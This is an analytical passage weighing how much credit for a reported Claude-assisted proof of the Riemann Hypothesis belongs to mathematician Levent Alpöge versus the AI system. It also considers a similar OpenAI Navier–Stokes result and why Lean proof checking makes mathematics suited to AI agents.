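This looks like the future in which a few people matter more, because one expert with a very capable system did something that generations of mathematicians had failed to do. But Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes Alpöge's description of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". If Claude was supplying some of the judgement by then, the case best fits the first prediction at the start of the work and the second by the end. This reading rests on one brief remark by Alpöge himself.

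It's hard to say how much Alpöge contributed. Anthropic reports that Claude had previously failed to resolve the hypothesis when asked, but produced a smaller result as a by-product. Claude wrote it up and recommended that a number theorist check it, which Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman then did. The later attempt may have succeeded because Alpöge directed it, because Claude had improved, or both. To find out, one would have to give the same version of Claude to other number theorists, and to people who know little about the subject, and see which of them could resolve the hypothesis.

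Other people may also have been able to do what Alpöge did. Harrison Dupré notes that in September OpenAI announced that a model had helped it solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Two such results from different companies in about three months suggest that the new systems mattered more than any one mathematician, even if each system still needed an expert to direct it.

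Mathematics also suits agents unusually well. Lean can reject a faulty proof immediately, so Claude could try many approaches without anyone having to judge them all. A laboratory has no such checker for a new training method, and may find out that a promising idea doesn't work only after using a large share of its chips to test it.
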